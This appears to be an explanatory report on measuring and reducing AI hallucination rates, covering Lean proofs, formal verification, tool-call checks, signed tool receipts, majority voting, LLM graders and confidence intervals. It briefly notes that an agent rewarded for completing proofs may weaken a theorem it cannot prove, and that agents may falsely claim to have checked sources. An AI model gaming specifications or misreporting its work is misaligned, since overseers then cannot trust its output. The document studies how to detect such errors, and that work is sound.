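4. The system may return nothing. The number 8,053 is prime, so a system that had to return two factors of it would have to deliver a false answer.

When all four conditions hold, a less accurate model lowers coverage but doesn't raise the error rate. An agent whose guesses at a number's factors are wrong 99 times out of 100 still never delivers a false pair, because the check catches every error. This is the zero-error case of the earlier formula for the error rate of delivered answers. The system that combines a database with a calculator also reaches zero, by declining every question those two can't answer.

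A system can have a low rate without meeting these conditions, as GPT-6 Astra did on the financial requests. But meeting them lets a developer infer the rate from how the system works. A developer who relies on the model alone has to establish it by counting errors, and there are few to count when the rate is very low.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language. A person or a model writes a theorem and then a proof. Every step has to follow from a definition, a rule of logic or a theorem that Lean has already accepted.

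For example, a proof that the square of an even number is even starts from the definition, which gives n = 2k for some whole number k. Squaring both sides gives n² = 4k² = 2 × (2k²), which is even by definition. If a model wrote n² = 2k² instead, Lean would stop with an error, because that equation doesn't follow from n = 2k.

| What the model writes | How Lean responds |
|---|---|
| A step that cites a theorem that does not exist | Error |
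| A step that uses a real theorem without showing that its conditions hold | Error, until the author proves the conditions |
| A placeholder in place of a missing proof | Accepts the file with a warning and records the gap |
| A new assumption, declared as an axiom | Accepts it and lists it among the theorem's assumptions |
| A correct proof of a different theorem from the one intended | Accepts it |

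The first four rows are easy to handle, since a program can reject any file with errors, gaps or unfamiliar axioms. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter if the agent hallucinates while it works, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

Two recent proofs show how much work this arrangement can support. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how much computation the permanent of a square grid of numbers requires. The permanent is the sum of every product that takes one number from each row and each column. For a grid with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, it is ad + bc. The determinant is the same sum with some signs reversed, here ad − bc, and computers can calculate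 it quickly even for large grids.

The theorem rules out a similar shortcut for the permanent. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations for an n × n grid, where c is a positive constant. That is more than any fixed power of n, because n^k equals exp(k × log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × log n whatever the value of k. Aaronson writes that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally require.

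Lean accepted all 73,000 lines of Anthropic's version, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The article adds that Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the same as the theorem in the paper. A person has to compare the two.

Lean catches mistakes that make a formal theorem false, because no proof of a false theorem can pass. The dangerous mistakes are the ones that make a theorem easier to prove. For example, in certain number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. The theorem has to exclude those systems, and a version without the exclusion would be false, so it couldn't be proved. But if a version accidentally defined "method" to allow only additions, it would be true for a trivial reason, since additions alone can't produce a product such as ad. Lean would accept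 the proof, although it would have no bearing on the conjecture.

How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents worked for about eleven days and produced 29,511 theorems in roughly 13 million lines. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. That line uses only powers and addition, so anyone who knows Lean's notation can confirm that it is Fermat's theorem. A statement of VP ≠ VNP also depends on definitions of a calculation and its size, and its author could make mistakes in those too.

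The agents made mistakes. One based a proof plan on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions, and another agent pointed out the error. Agents also usually checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. These reviews saved time, but the correctness of the final proof doesn't depend on them. The proof has no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent checkers also accepted it, which guards against a bug in Lean itself.

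### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

The same approach works for software if the theorem describes how a program behaves. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines for Rocq, another proof checker, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is too much text for people to review by hand, but they don't have to because Rocq checks the proofs.

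The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, a technique called fuzzing. These test programs were automatically converted into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the programs never fail on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

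EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers crashes at those 239 entry points, which is a narrower claim than "123 libraries without bugs".

| | Inside the guarantee | Outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whatever the 239 test programs run | Functions that no test program calls |
| Input | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
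| Environment | A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Versions for other processors, and any difference between the model and a real machine |
| Behavior | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results that cause no crash |

The last row matters most to anyone who equates "proved" with "correct". A library that decompresses files could return a document with two paragraphs swapped and still satisfy the theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs of this kind, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

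A stronger specification can also rule out wrong results. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to its published standard. This was possible because somebody had already specified exactly what zlib should do, and most software has no such specification.

A proof about a program also doesn't cover the software it runs on. The blogger kirancodes had Claude spend a night fuzzing a compression library written in Lean, with more than 105 million test runs. The most serious bug was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. A proof about the library could not have prevented this error, though the error is not evidence that Lean has accepted a false theorem.

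### Errors in the specification

Once a checker rejects every invalid proof, most of the remaining risk lies in the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean: "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became a provable theorem.

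Such errors are common when models write the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning, so about a third or more of those that compiled meant something else. In tests on real software systems, specifications by frontier models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. When researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper on the method, and the result had little to do with Etcd's own code.

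A second model is an imperfect safeguard here too. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models judging software specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs also has an incentive to weaken a theorem it can't prove.

These figures come from jobs in which each output needed its own specification. The first condition is much easier to meet when many jobs share one specification. For example, experts can spend weeks reviewing a rule that the account number on every invoice must match the supplier's record, and a company's payment system can then apply that rule to millions of payments. A new research question needs a new specification, which nobody will spend weeks reviewing.

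Public descriptions of a proof can also be broader than the proof. SP1 Hypercube is a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In October 2025, its developer announced a project to verify all of the system's core components in Lean. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Buyers of a "formally verified" product can ask for the theorem to see what was proved.

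### Fixed sets of answers

A much simpler checker tests whether an output is on a known list. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) applies this to tool calls. Before a call runs, a program confirms that the tool is in the registry, that the tool accepts every argument in the call, that no required argument is missing, and that each value has a permitted type. It would reject a call to an invented tool named "wipe_disk", or a bank transfer whose amount is text instead of a number.

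Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke hallucinated tool calls. The models produced 322, and none got past the full set of checks. The same registry determined which calls counted as hallucinated and which ones the program rejected, so the zero follows from the definitions and, as Iyer acknowledges, is not a measured success rate. As long as the registry is correct, the checks still guarantee that a call to an unlisted tool never runs.

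The check can't detect when an agent has chosen the wrong tool. If "read_file" and "delete_file" both take only a file name, an agent that should read a report but calls "delete_file" has still made a valid call. Iyer scripted 400 calls that named one tool but had arguments meant for another, and 61 passed. On a more realistic set of tools, the share that passed fell to 1.5%, probably because those tools had fewer arguments in common. A valid call can also contain a wrong value, such as $5,000 instead of $500.

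Two of Iyer's other results concern the third and fourth conditions. One alternative checker matched misspelled tool names to the closest real ones, and it let through about a third of the invented names. Rejecting those calls would have been safer. But strict rejection reduced coverage when an agent used tools from several suppliers and two of them used the same tool name, because it rejected every legitimate call that didn't specify the supplier.

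A list can also restrict the answers themselves. *בלי הזיות* (קאהאן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, describes Jev, a model that the startup TypeSafe AI launched in September 2026. Jev receives structured data and questions with predefined sets of answers, and returns one of those answers with a confidence score. Because it doesn't write text, it can't invent a court case or a reason for Norvane's growth.

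A model that can only choose from a fixed list of categories can still choose the wrong one. Suppose it sorts 10,000 customer emails into five categories and gets 98% right. It invents no categories, but it misfiles 200 emails. These errors could send complaints to the sales department, whether or not the definition in use counts them as hallucinations.

The confidence scores can improve accuracy more than the fixed list does. TypeSafe trains Jev to give a low score when its answer is likely to be wrong, so a company can send those cases to a person. If 150 of the 200 errors are among the 1,000 emails with the lowest scores, sending those emails to a person leaves 50 errors in the other 9,000, or 0.56%. But the score comes from the same model as the answer, so it is not an independent check.

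### Records of what the agent did

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that checks an agent's answers against a signed version of its trace.

Each time the harness runs a tool, it writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and hashes of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one. The model then writes its answer, labels each claim as a tool result, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing turned up, or an opinion, and names the receipt that supports it. A program checks each claim against its receipt, which takes about 12 milliseconds per response.

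The Norvane example shows what such a comparison can and can't catch.

| Statement | What the receipts contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked these figures against the press release" | No call that opened a press release | Caught |
| "The search found two documents", when it found five | A result count of five | Caught |
| "Growth came mainly from new orders in Asia" | Nothing on the subject | Flagged as unsupported |
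| "Revenue was $476.0 million", the preliminary figure | A news story with that figure | Passes, though false |
| "Revenue grew 10.6%", after division by the wrong year | A calculator result of 10.6% | Passes, though false |
| "The search found no lawsuits", when the database was offline | An empty result | Passes, though misleading |

The last three statements pass because they agree with the receipts. Basu lists incorrect tool data and faulty reasoning among the errors the system can't detect. A subtly misleading paraphrase can also go undetected, because a receipt stores only selected facts from the output.

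Basu tested the system on 1,800 responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. It caught 94.2% of references to tools that had never run, 91.3% of false reports that nothing turned up, 82.3% of inferences presented as facts and 78.4% of citations to pages the agent had never opened. It also wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally common types of error average 87%.

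The misses presumably occur when the system works out what a sentence claims, because the next step, looking up a receipt, can't go wrong. Models also left out the required labels in 8% to 15% of responses. If 5% of an agent's responses contained such errors and the system withheld everything it flagged, an 87% detection rate would leave errors in about 0.7% of delivered responses. That is below the 1% threshold but far above 0.1%. Real errors may also be harder to catch than inserted ones.

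A harness can do better by having a program write these statements instead of the model. The program can print which tests ran, when they ran and how many passed, just as a program delivered the flights in Hoang's travel agent. The list is then as reliable as the log. This works only for plain facts about the job, and somebody still has to decide whether the agent ran the right tests.

### A million steps without an error

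The strongest evidence for near-zero error without an outside checker comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025), in which language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. With an error rate of even 0.01% per move, a model would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

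The researchers split the job as finely as possible, with a separate model call for each move. Each call received only the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy that determines the next move, so mistakes earlier in the history couldn't distract the model. The system discarded any response that was unusually long or had the wrong format, since such responses are more likely to be wrong. It repeated each call until one answer led every other by k votes. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and k = 3, the system completed all the moves without an error.

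Suppose each response is right with probability p, the responses are independent, and all wrong responses agree on the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The right move then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, this gives the following results.

| Required lead k | Wrong moves | Chance of 1,048,575 right moves | Average calls per move |
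|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer but adds only about one call per move. A job a thousand times as long would need a lead of six instead of four to have at least as good a chance of success, which would take about 50% more calls per move. The lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of calls is roughly proportional to s × log s.

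Voting makes a fairly reliable model extremely reliable, but only if, at each step, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a larger lead makes the vote more likely to choose that answer. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that such steps are common in factual questions. For example, a model that has learned a false founding year for Norvane will repeat it in every vote.

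The puzzle avoids this problem because each call contains everything needed to work out the answer. Each step also has exactly one right move, and a program can count the votes because responses that give the same move match exactly. Two correct paragraphs about Norvane's growth, by contrast, would probably share few sentences. Most importantly, the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment shows that a system of models can carry out a very long plan without error, but not that it can come up with the right plan.

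### Tests that wrong programs pass

Software tests only partly meet the conditions. A program runs them and can block whatever fails, but most tests try only a few inputs, so incorrect code can pass. For example, an agent might write a leap-year function that accepts every year divisible by four. The function would pass tests that require "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for 2023. It would also return "yes" for 2100, which is divisible by four but won't be a leap year.

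Far more testing doesn't necessarily close the gap. The 123 libraries had already passed an enormous number of tests in Google's fuzzing, but according to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed while it worked on the proofs. One bug, in libexpat, a library for reading structured text, allowed certain inputs to overwrite memory.

A test suite can reliably show whether a program passes its tests, but those tests cover only a sample of what the user needs. An agent that works until all tests pass can deliver a program that fails on other inputs, even though it truthfully reports that all tests passed. Tests are still one of the best checks available for everyday software, and they work best when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all.

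### Splitting an open task

A research report has no complete specification, but some of its parts do. In a report on Norvane, a program could copy the revenue figures from the filing, calculate the growth rate with a fixed formula, confirm that each quotation appears word for word in its source, and print the list of documents the agent opened. It could also look up each citation and remove the invented ones, but this would not catch real sources that fail to support the claim.

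Splitting helps more when such programs can cover more of the report. If a report has 40 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, it has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim. If programs make 30 of the claims error-free, that chance falls to about 10%. Reducing it to 0.1% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 for each of the remaining ten claims, which no program can check. These are likely to include claims about why revenue grew, whether the growth will last, and which of two conflicting sources deserves more trust.

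A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it passes its check. For example, the agent might not tell an investor that Norvane's largest customer has just cancelled its contract. Omissions aren't hallucinations, so a hallucination rate of zero doesn't rule them out.

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also began as one large problem, which the agents themselves broke into thousands of smaller ones. This was safe because Lean checked both the parts and how they fit together. If the agents had left out a necessary theorem, the final proof would have failed. But a report with a missing part looks finished, and only a reader who knows the subject is likely to notice.

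## Can a grader measure an error rate this low?

An automatic grader can't measure an error rate this low on its own if the answers are open-ended. Graders typically agree with people on 75% to 97% of claims, which is enough to tell an agent that gets 20% of its claims wrong from one that gets 5% wrong. But when only one claim in a thousand is false, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the agent's. People can improve the estimate by rechecking the claims the grader flags and testing the grader on planted errors, but they may still miss a false claim if the grader makes the same mistake as the agent and doesn't flag it.

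### From an answer to a verdict

To grade a long answer, a grader has to extract its claims, gather evidence for each one and decide whether the evidence supports it. The grader that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard works like this:

1. A model extracts the claims from the answer, along with the source cited for each.
2. The grader searches the web up to five times per claim, collecting five results each time, and stops when it has enough evidence.
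3. It opens the most promising results, including PDFs, and keeps up to about 1,500 words of relevant passages.
4. A model compares the claim with these passages. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

The first step, extracting claims, determines which errors a grader can count. HalluHard extracts only claims that come with a citation, so it doesn't count invented facts that lack one. Its extractor was thorough with cited claims in ten answers, where it found all 120 that two graduate students had both found, plus seven valid ones that at least one student had missed.

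A claim can change meaning when it is taken out of context. Suppose a report on Norvane says "Revenue fell 4%" in a paragraph about its German subsidiary. On its own, the sentence seems to be about the whole company, whose revenue rose 11.9%, so a grader would mark a true statement as false. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. In programming, adding context often would change the verdict. If an answer defines a function and then uses it, a grader that sees only the code using it will search the web, find no such function and mark it as invented. HalluHard's grader therefore reads programming answers whole.

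The search for evidence can also fail. SAFE, an older grader that many studies use, reads only the snippets a search engine shows for each result. One HalluHard answer described how hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could contribute to a rare particle decay. The cited review supported this, but the snippets didn't include the relevant passage, so SAFE rejected the claim. HalluHard's grader opened the review and accepted the claim.

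*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several graders on claims from AI-written research reports. SAFE accepted only 40.6% of the supported claims, because graders of this type often reject a claim when their search fails. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted 98.9% of the supported claims, but its other scores imply that it also accepted about three-quarters of the unsupported ones. Such agents tend to count a source as support when it merely covers the same topic as the claim.

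In the last step, a grader needs a rule for claims it can neither confirm nor refute. Counting unsupported claims as false would be a serious mistake, since 43% to 91% of the untraceable claims in *AgenticFinBench* were true. The benchmark's auditor marks a claim as refuted only when it finds contradicting evidence, then rechecks the claim against the full response in case extraction distorted it.

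This caution leaves some claims unverified, so the true rate for GPT-6 Astra could be anywhere between 0.03% and 1.38%, even if all the auditor's other verdicts were right.

### Agreement with people

Evaluators usually validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones. According to the GPT-5 system card, people agreed with OpenAI's factuality grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* compared the small model gpt-5-nano with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies.

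| Grader | Question | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard | Does the cited source exist as described? | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| HalluHard | Does the source support the claim? | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| *AgenticFinBench* | Does the trace support the claim? | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| *AgenticFinBench* | Is the claim true? | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 | Is the claim true? | 75% | – |
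| gpt-5-nano | Is the claim true? | 76.5% and 77.0% | 73.0% |

The HalluHard figures come from about 120 claims, so the 87.9% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A separate check of 100 verdicts on legal claims gave similar results, 94% for references and 86% for content.

Researchers often accept a grader once it agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. Such a grader is about as good as one person, which may not be good enough. When two people disagree about whether a claim is true, at least one of them is wrong. The two students disagreed on 27% of the claims, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%.

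Short answers are easier to grade. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 98.2% of 4,160 responses, although a shared verdict can still be wrong.

When errors are rare, a grader can be right almost every time and still miss every error. If 0.1% of claims are false, a grader that approves every claim is right 99.9% of the time. An evaluator needs to measure separately what share of false claims the grader catches and what share of true claims it wrongly flags.

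### More false alarms than errors

As in the earlier formula for checks, let p be the true error rate, s the share of errors caught and f the share of true claims wrongly flagged. The grader then reports a rate of

r = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The table shows the result for 100,000 claims and a grader that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of true ones.

| True rate | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Reported rate | False alarms, as a share of flags |
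|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 5.45% | 17% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 1.89% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 1.09% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 1.01% | 99% |

If an agent's error rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, its reported rate would barely change. Even an agent that made no errors would appear to get 1% of its claims wrong.

A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic for difficult material. The most accurate grader that Huang and colleagues tested was their own system running on GPT-5. Its published scores imply that it rejected about 8% of supported claims and accepted about a fifth of unsupported ones. With those error rates, an agent with a true hallucination rate of 0.1% would have a measured rate of about 8%. The test used hard research claims, many selected as likely to be wrong, so the grader would probably do better on ordinary claims.

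A very low reported rate, however, is evidence that false alarms are rare. *AgenticFinBench* reported hallucinations in 2 of Astra's 7,380 claims, whereas a false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 74. Requiring contradicting evidence seems to have prevented most false alarms, so the main doubt about Astra's 0.03% rate is how many errors the auditor missed. The auditor classified about 1,090 claims as true but absent from the trace. If 1% of those were false, Astra would have 13 hallucinated claims instead of 2, a rate of 0.18%.

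### Subtracting the false alarms

An evaluator who knows s and f can correct the reported rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving an equation like the one above for the true rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders, with s and f estimated from a calibration set of claims that people have also labeled. In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives the correct rate of 0.1%.

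But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the evaluator estimates f as 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.21%. If the estimate is 1.1%, the corrected rate is slightly negative. Evaluators normally replace a negative rate with zero, so a small calibration error could make the agent look flawless.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. Rewritten for an error rate, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

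[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₁ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₂] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of claims graded, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of true and false claims in the calibration set. When p is tiny, the last term in the brackets almost vanishes. Grading more claims shrinks the first term, which leaves the uncertainty about false alarms.

With 1,000 true claims in the calibration set, the 95% margin of error is at least 0.7 percentage points, seven times the rate being measured. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 48,000 hand-checked true claims. If people checked 48,000 of the agent's claims without a grader, the margin would be about 0.03 points. At this error rate, the correction requires more human work than it saves.

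A grader's calibration on one agent may not hold for another, so reusing it to save work can give misleading results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a set of biology questions. One grader's Youden's J (s − f), which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A comparison that used the same calibration for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

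When errors are rare, much smaller differences in the grader's error rates can have the same effect. Suppose two agents both have a true rate of 0.1%, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of one agent's true claims and 1.5% of the other's, perhaps because the second writes more technically. Correcting the second agent's rate with the first agent's calibration gives 0.66% instead of 0.1%. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of model and grader separately.

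### Rechecking by hand

People can remove the false alarms by rechecking every flag, so the evaluator would no longer need to know f. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, people would review 1,089 claims instead of 100,000 and confirm 90 errors. The resulting rate, 0.09%, is slightly too low because the grader missed ten false claims.

Those ten are among 98,911 claims that the grader approved, so a person would have to check, on average, about 9,900 of them to find one. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to build a test of 944 research claims. At that pace, checking 9,900 claims would take over 4,000 hours.

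An easier way to estimate how many errors the grader misses is to plant some, by making true claims false, and count how many it catches. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, s is about 90%, and dividing the 90 confirmed errors by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 100. A small error in s changes this total only slightly, since an s of 88% would give 102.

The planted errors have to be as hard to notice as the agent's own. Huang and colleagues based theirs on errors that models had really made, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. If a grader catches 90% of planted errors but only 45% of the agent's own, the estimated error rate will be half the true rate.

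Experts miss errors too. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Since 120 of these claims contained planted errors, the specialists must have missed at least 33. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers.

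This is encouraging for rechecking flagged claims, because the reviewer has a specific objection to assess. A reviewer looking for errors among approved claims has no objection to start from, and the grader's reasoning may make a false claim more convincing.

### Wrong answer keys and disputed claims

A test with reference answers avoids much of this work, but the answers can be wrong. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so a perfect agent would appear to have an error rate of about 3%, which is 30 times the 0.1% threshold.

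Evaluators can recheck every answer that conflicts with the key. When Huang and colleagues did this with their checker on two older datasets, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other. Most of its apparent errors came from wrong, ambiguous or disputable labels. But evaluators who recheck only the disagreements will miss cases where the checker and the key made the same mistake.

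Experts sometimes disagree because they apply different standards. One of HalluHard's annotators wanted a claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. The two disagreed on 7.5% of content judgments. Both standards are reasonable, but a rate of 0.1% means little if choosing between them changes the verdict on several percent of claims. Evaluators should set the standard before grading and publish the share of disputed claims alongside the error rate.

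### When the grader makes the same mistake

An agent and its grader can rely on the same bad source. If an agent takes Norvane's preliminary revenue from the news story, a grader searching the web may find the same story and confirm the figure. Giving the grader the company's final accounts would prevent this, but an evaluator can't supply the right document for every claim in an open-ended report.

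A grader and the model it grades can also share a false belief. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when they had got the question wrong themselves. A grader that works this way is therefore a poor choice for measuring the error rate of an agent that almost never errs.

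Using several graders helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The paper estimates that the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent graders. Their errors may overlap more or less when they check factual claims instead of comparing responses.

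Human review doesn't always correct a shared mistake either. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, the specialists and the AI checker were both wrong about 16 of the 143 hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of them after reading the checker's reasoning.

The problem gets worse if the agent has already checked its work with the model that later grades it, because the remaining errors are the ones that model tends to miss. Suppose the agent writes 100,000 claims, 1,000 of them false, and the check removes 900 of the false ones. If the grader does no better than the second Opus review in Song's experiment, it will find about 9 of the 100 remaining errors. Even if people removed every false alarm, the evaluator would report an error rate of about 0.01%, when the true rate is about 0.1%.

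## How many tests, and of what kind, would support the claim?

An evaluator who finds no errors needs about 300 tests to support a claim that an agent's hallucination rate is below 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. These numbers hold only if the tests are independent, use a random sample of real user requests, and run on the same model and harness as the product. GPT-6 Astra's 230 financial requests are too few to support even the 1% claim.

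### The rule of three

If an agent hallucinates in a share p of its responses, the chance that n independent responses are all free of hallucination is (1 − p)^n. After n clean responses, an evaluator can rule out any value of p that would have made such a result unlikely. The usual standard for "unlikely" is 5%, so the highest rate that remains plausible satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

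p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n clean responses in a row support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n. At a true rate of 1%, for example, 300 clean responses in a row would happen only 4.9% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so a claim of "below 0.1%" needs about 4,600 clean responses.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, advises asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness matters just as much for agents. If a grader misses half of all errors, 3,000 responses with no detected errors support only the same upper bound on the error rate as 1,500 would with a perfect grader.

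The result is only an upper limit on the hallucination rate. Finding no hallucinations in 3,000 responses is consistent with a true rate of 0.09% as well as a rate of zero.

A few errors don't rule out a low rate, but they increase the number of tests needed to support it.

| Errors found | Tests needed for "below 1%" | For "below 0.1%" | For "below 0.01%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
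| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 4 | 920 | 9,200 | 92,000 |

The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. If they plan 3,000 tests, find an error and then extend the run to 4,750, the agent gets a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of approving a bad agent above 5%.

Choosing the best of several results has a similar effect. If a developer tests five versions of an agent, each with a true error rate of 0.1%, there is a 23% chance that at least one makes no errors in 3,000 tests. OpenAI notes that the scores in its launch post for Astra are the best at any level of reasoning effort. If that applies to the hallucination benchmark too, the 4.2% is the lowest of several results.

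### Two errors in 230

Astra hallucinated in 2 of its 230 responses in *AgenticFinBench*, or 0.87%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.1%. If the true hallucination rate were at the lower end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or more errors, and the same chance of two or fewer if it were at the upper end.

The published interval, zero to 2.2%, is narrower because Zhou and colleagues used a bootstrap. A computer draws 230 questions at random from the original 230, allowing repeats, and calculates the rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of those rates.

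*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using this method, or the textbook formula based on the normal distribution, for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Both methods fail when there are no errors, because they give an interval of zero width. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 32% chance of making no errors in 230 requests, and either method would then give its rate as exactly zero.

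| Method | Interval for 2 errors in 230 | Interval for 0 errors in 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | −0.3% to 2.1% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson score | 0.2% to 3.1% | 0% to 1.6% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.1% to 3.1% | 0% to 1.6% |

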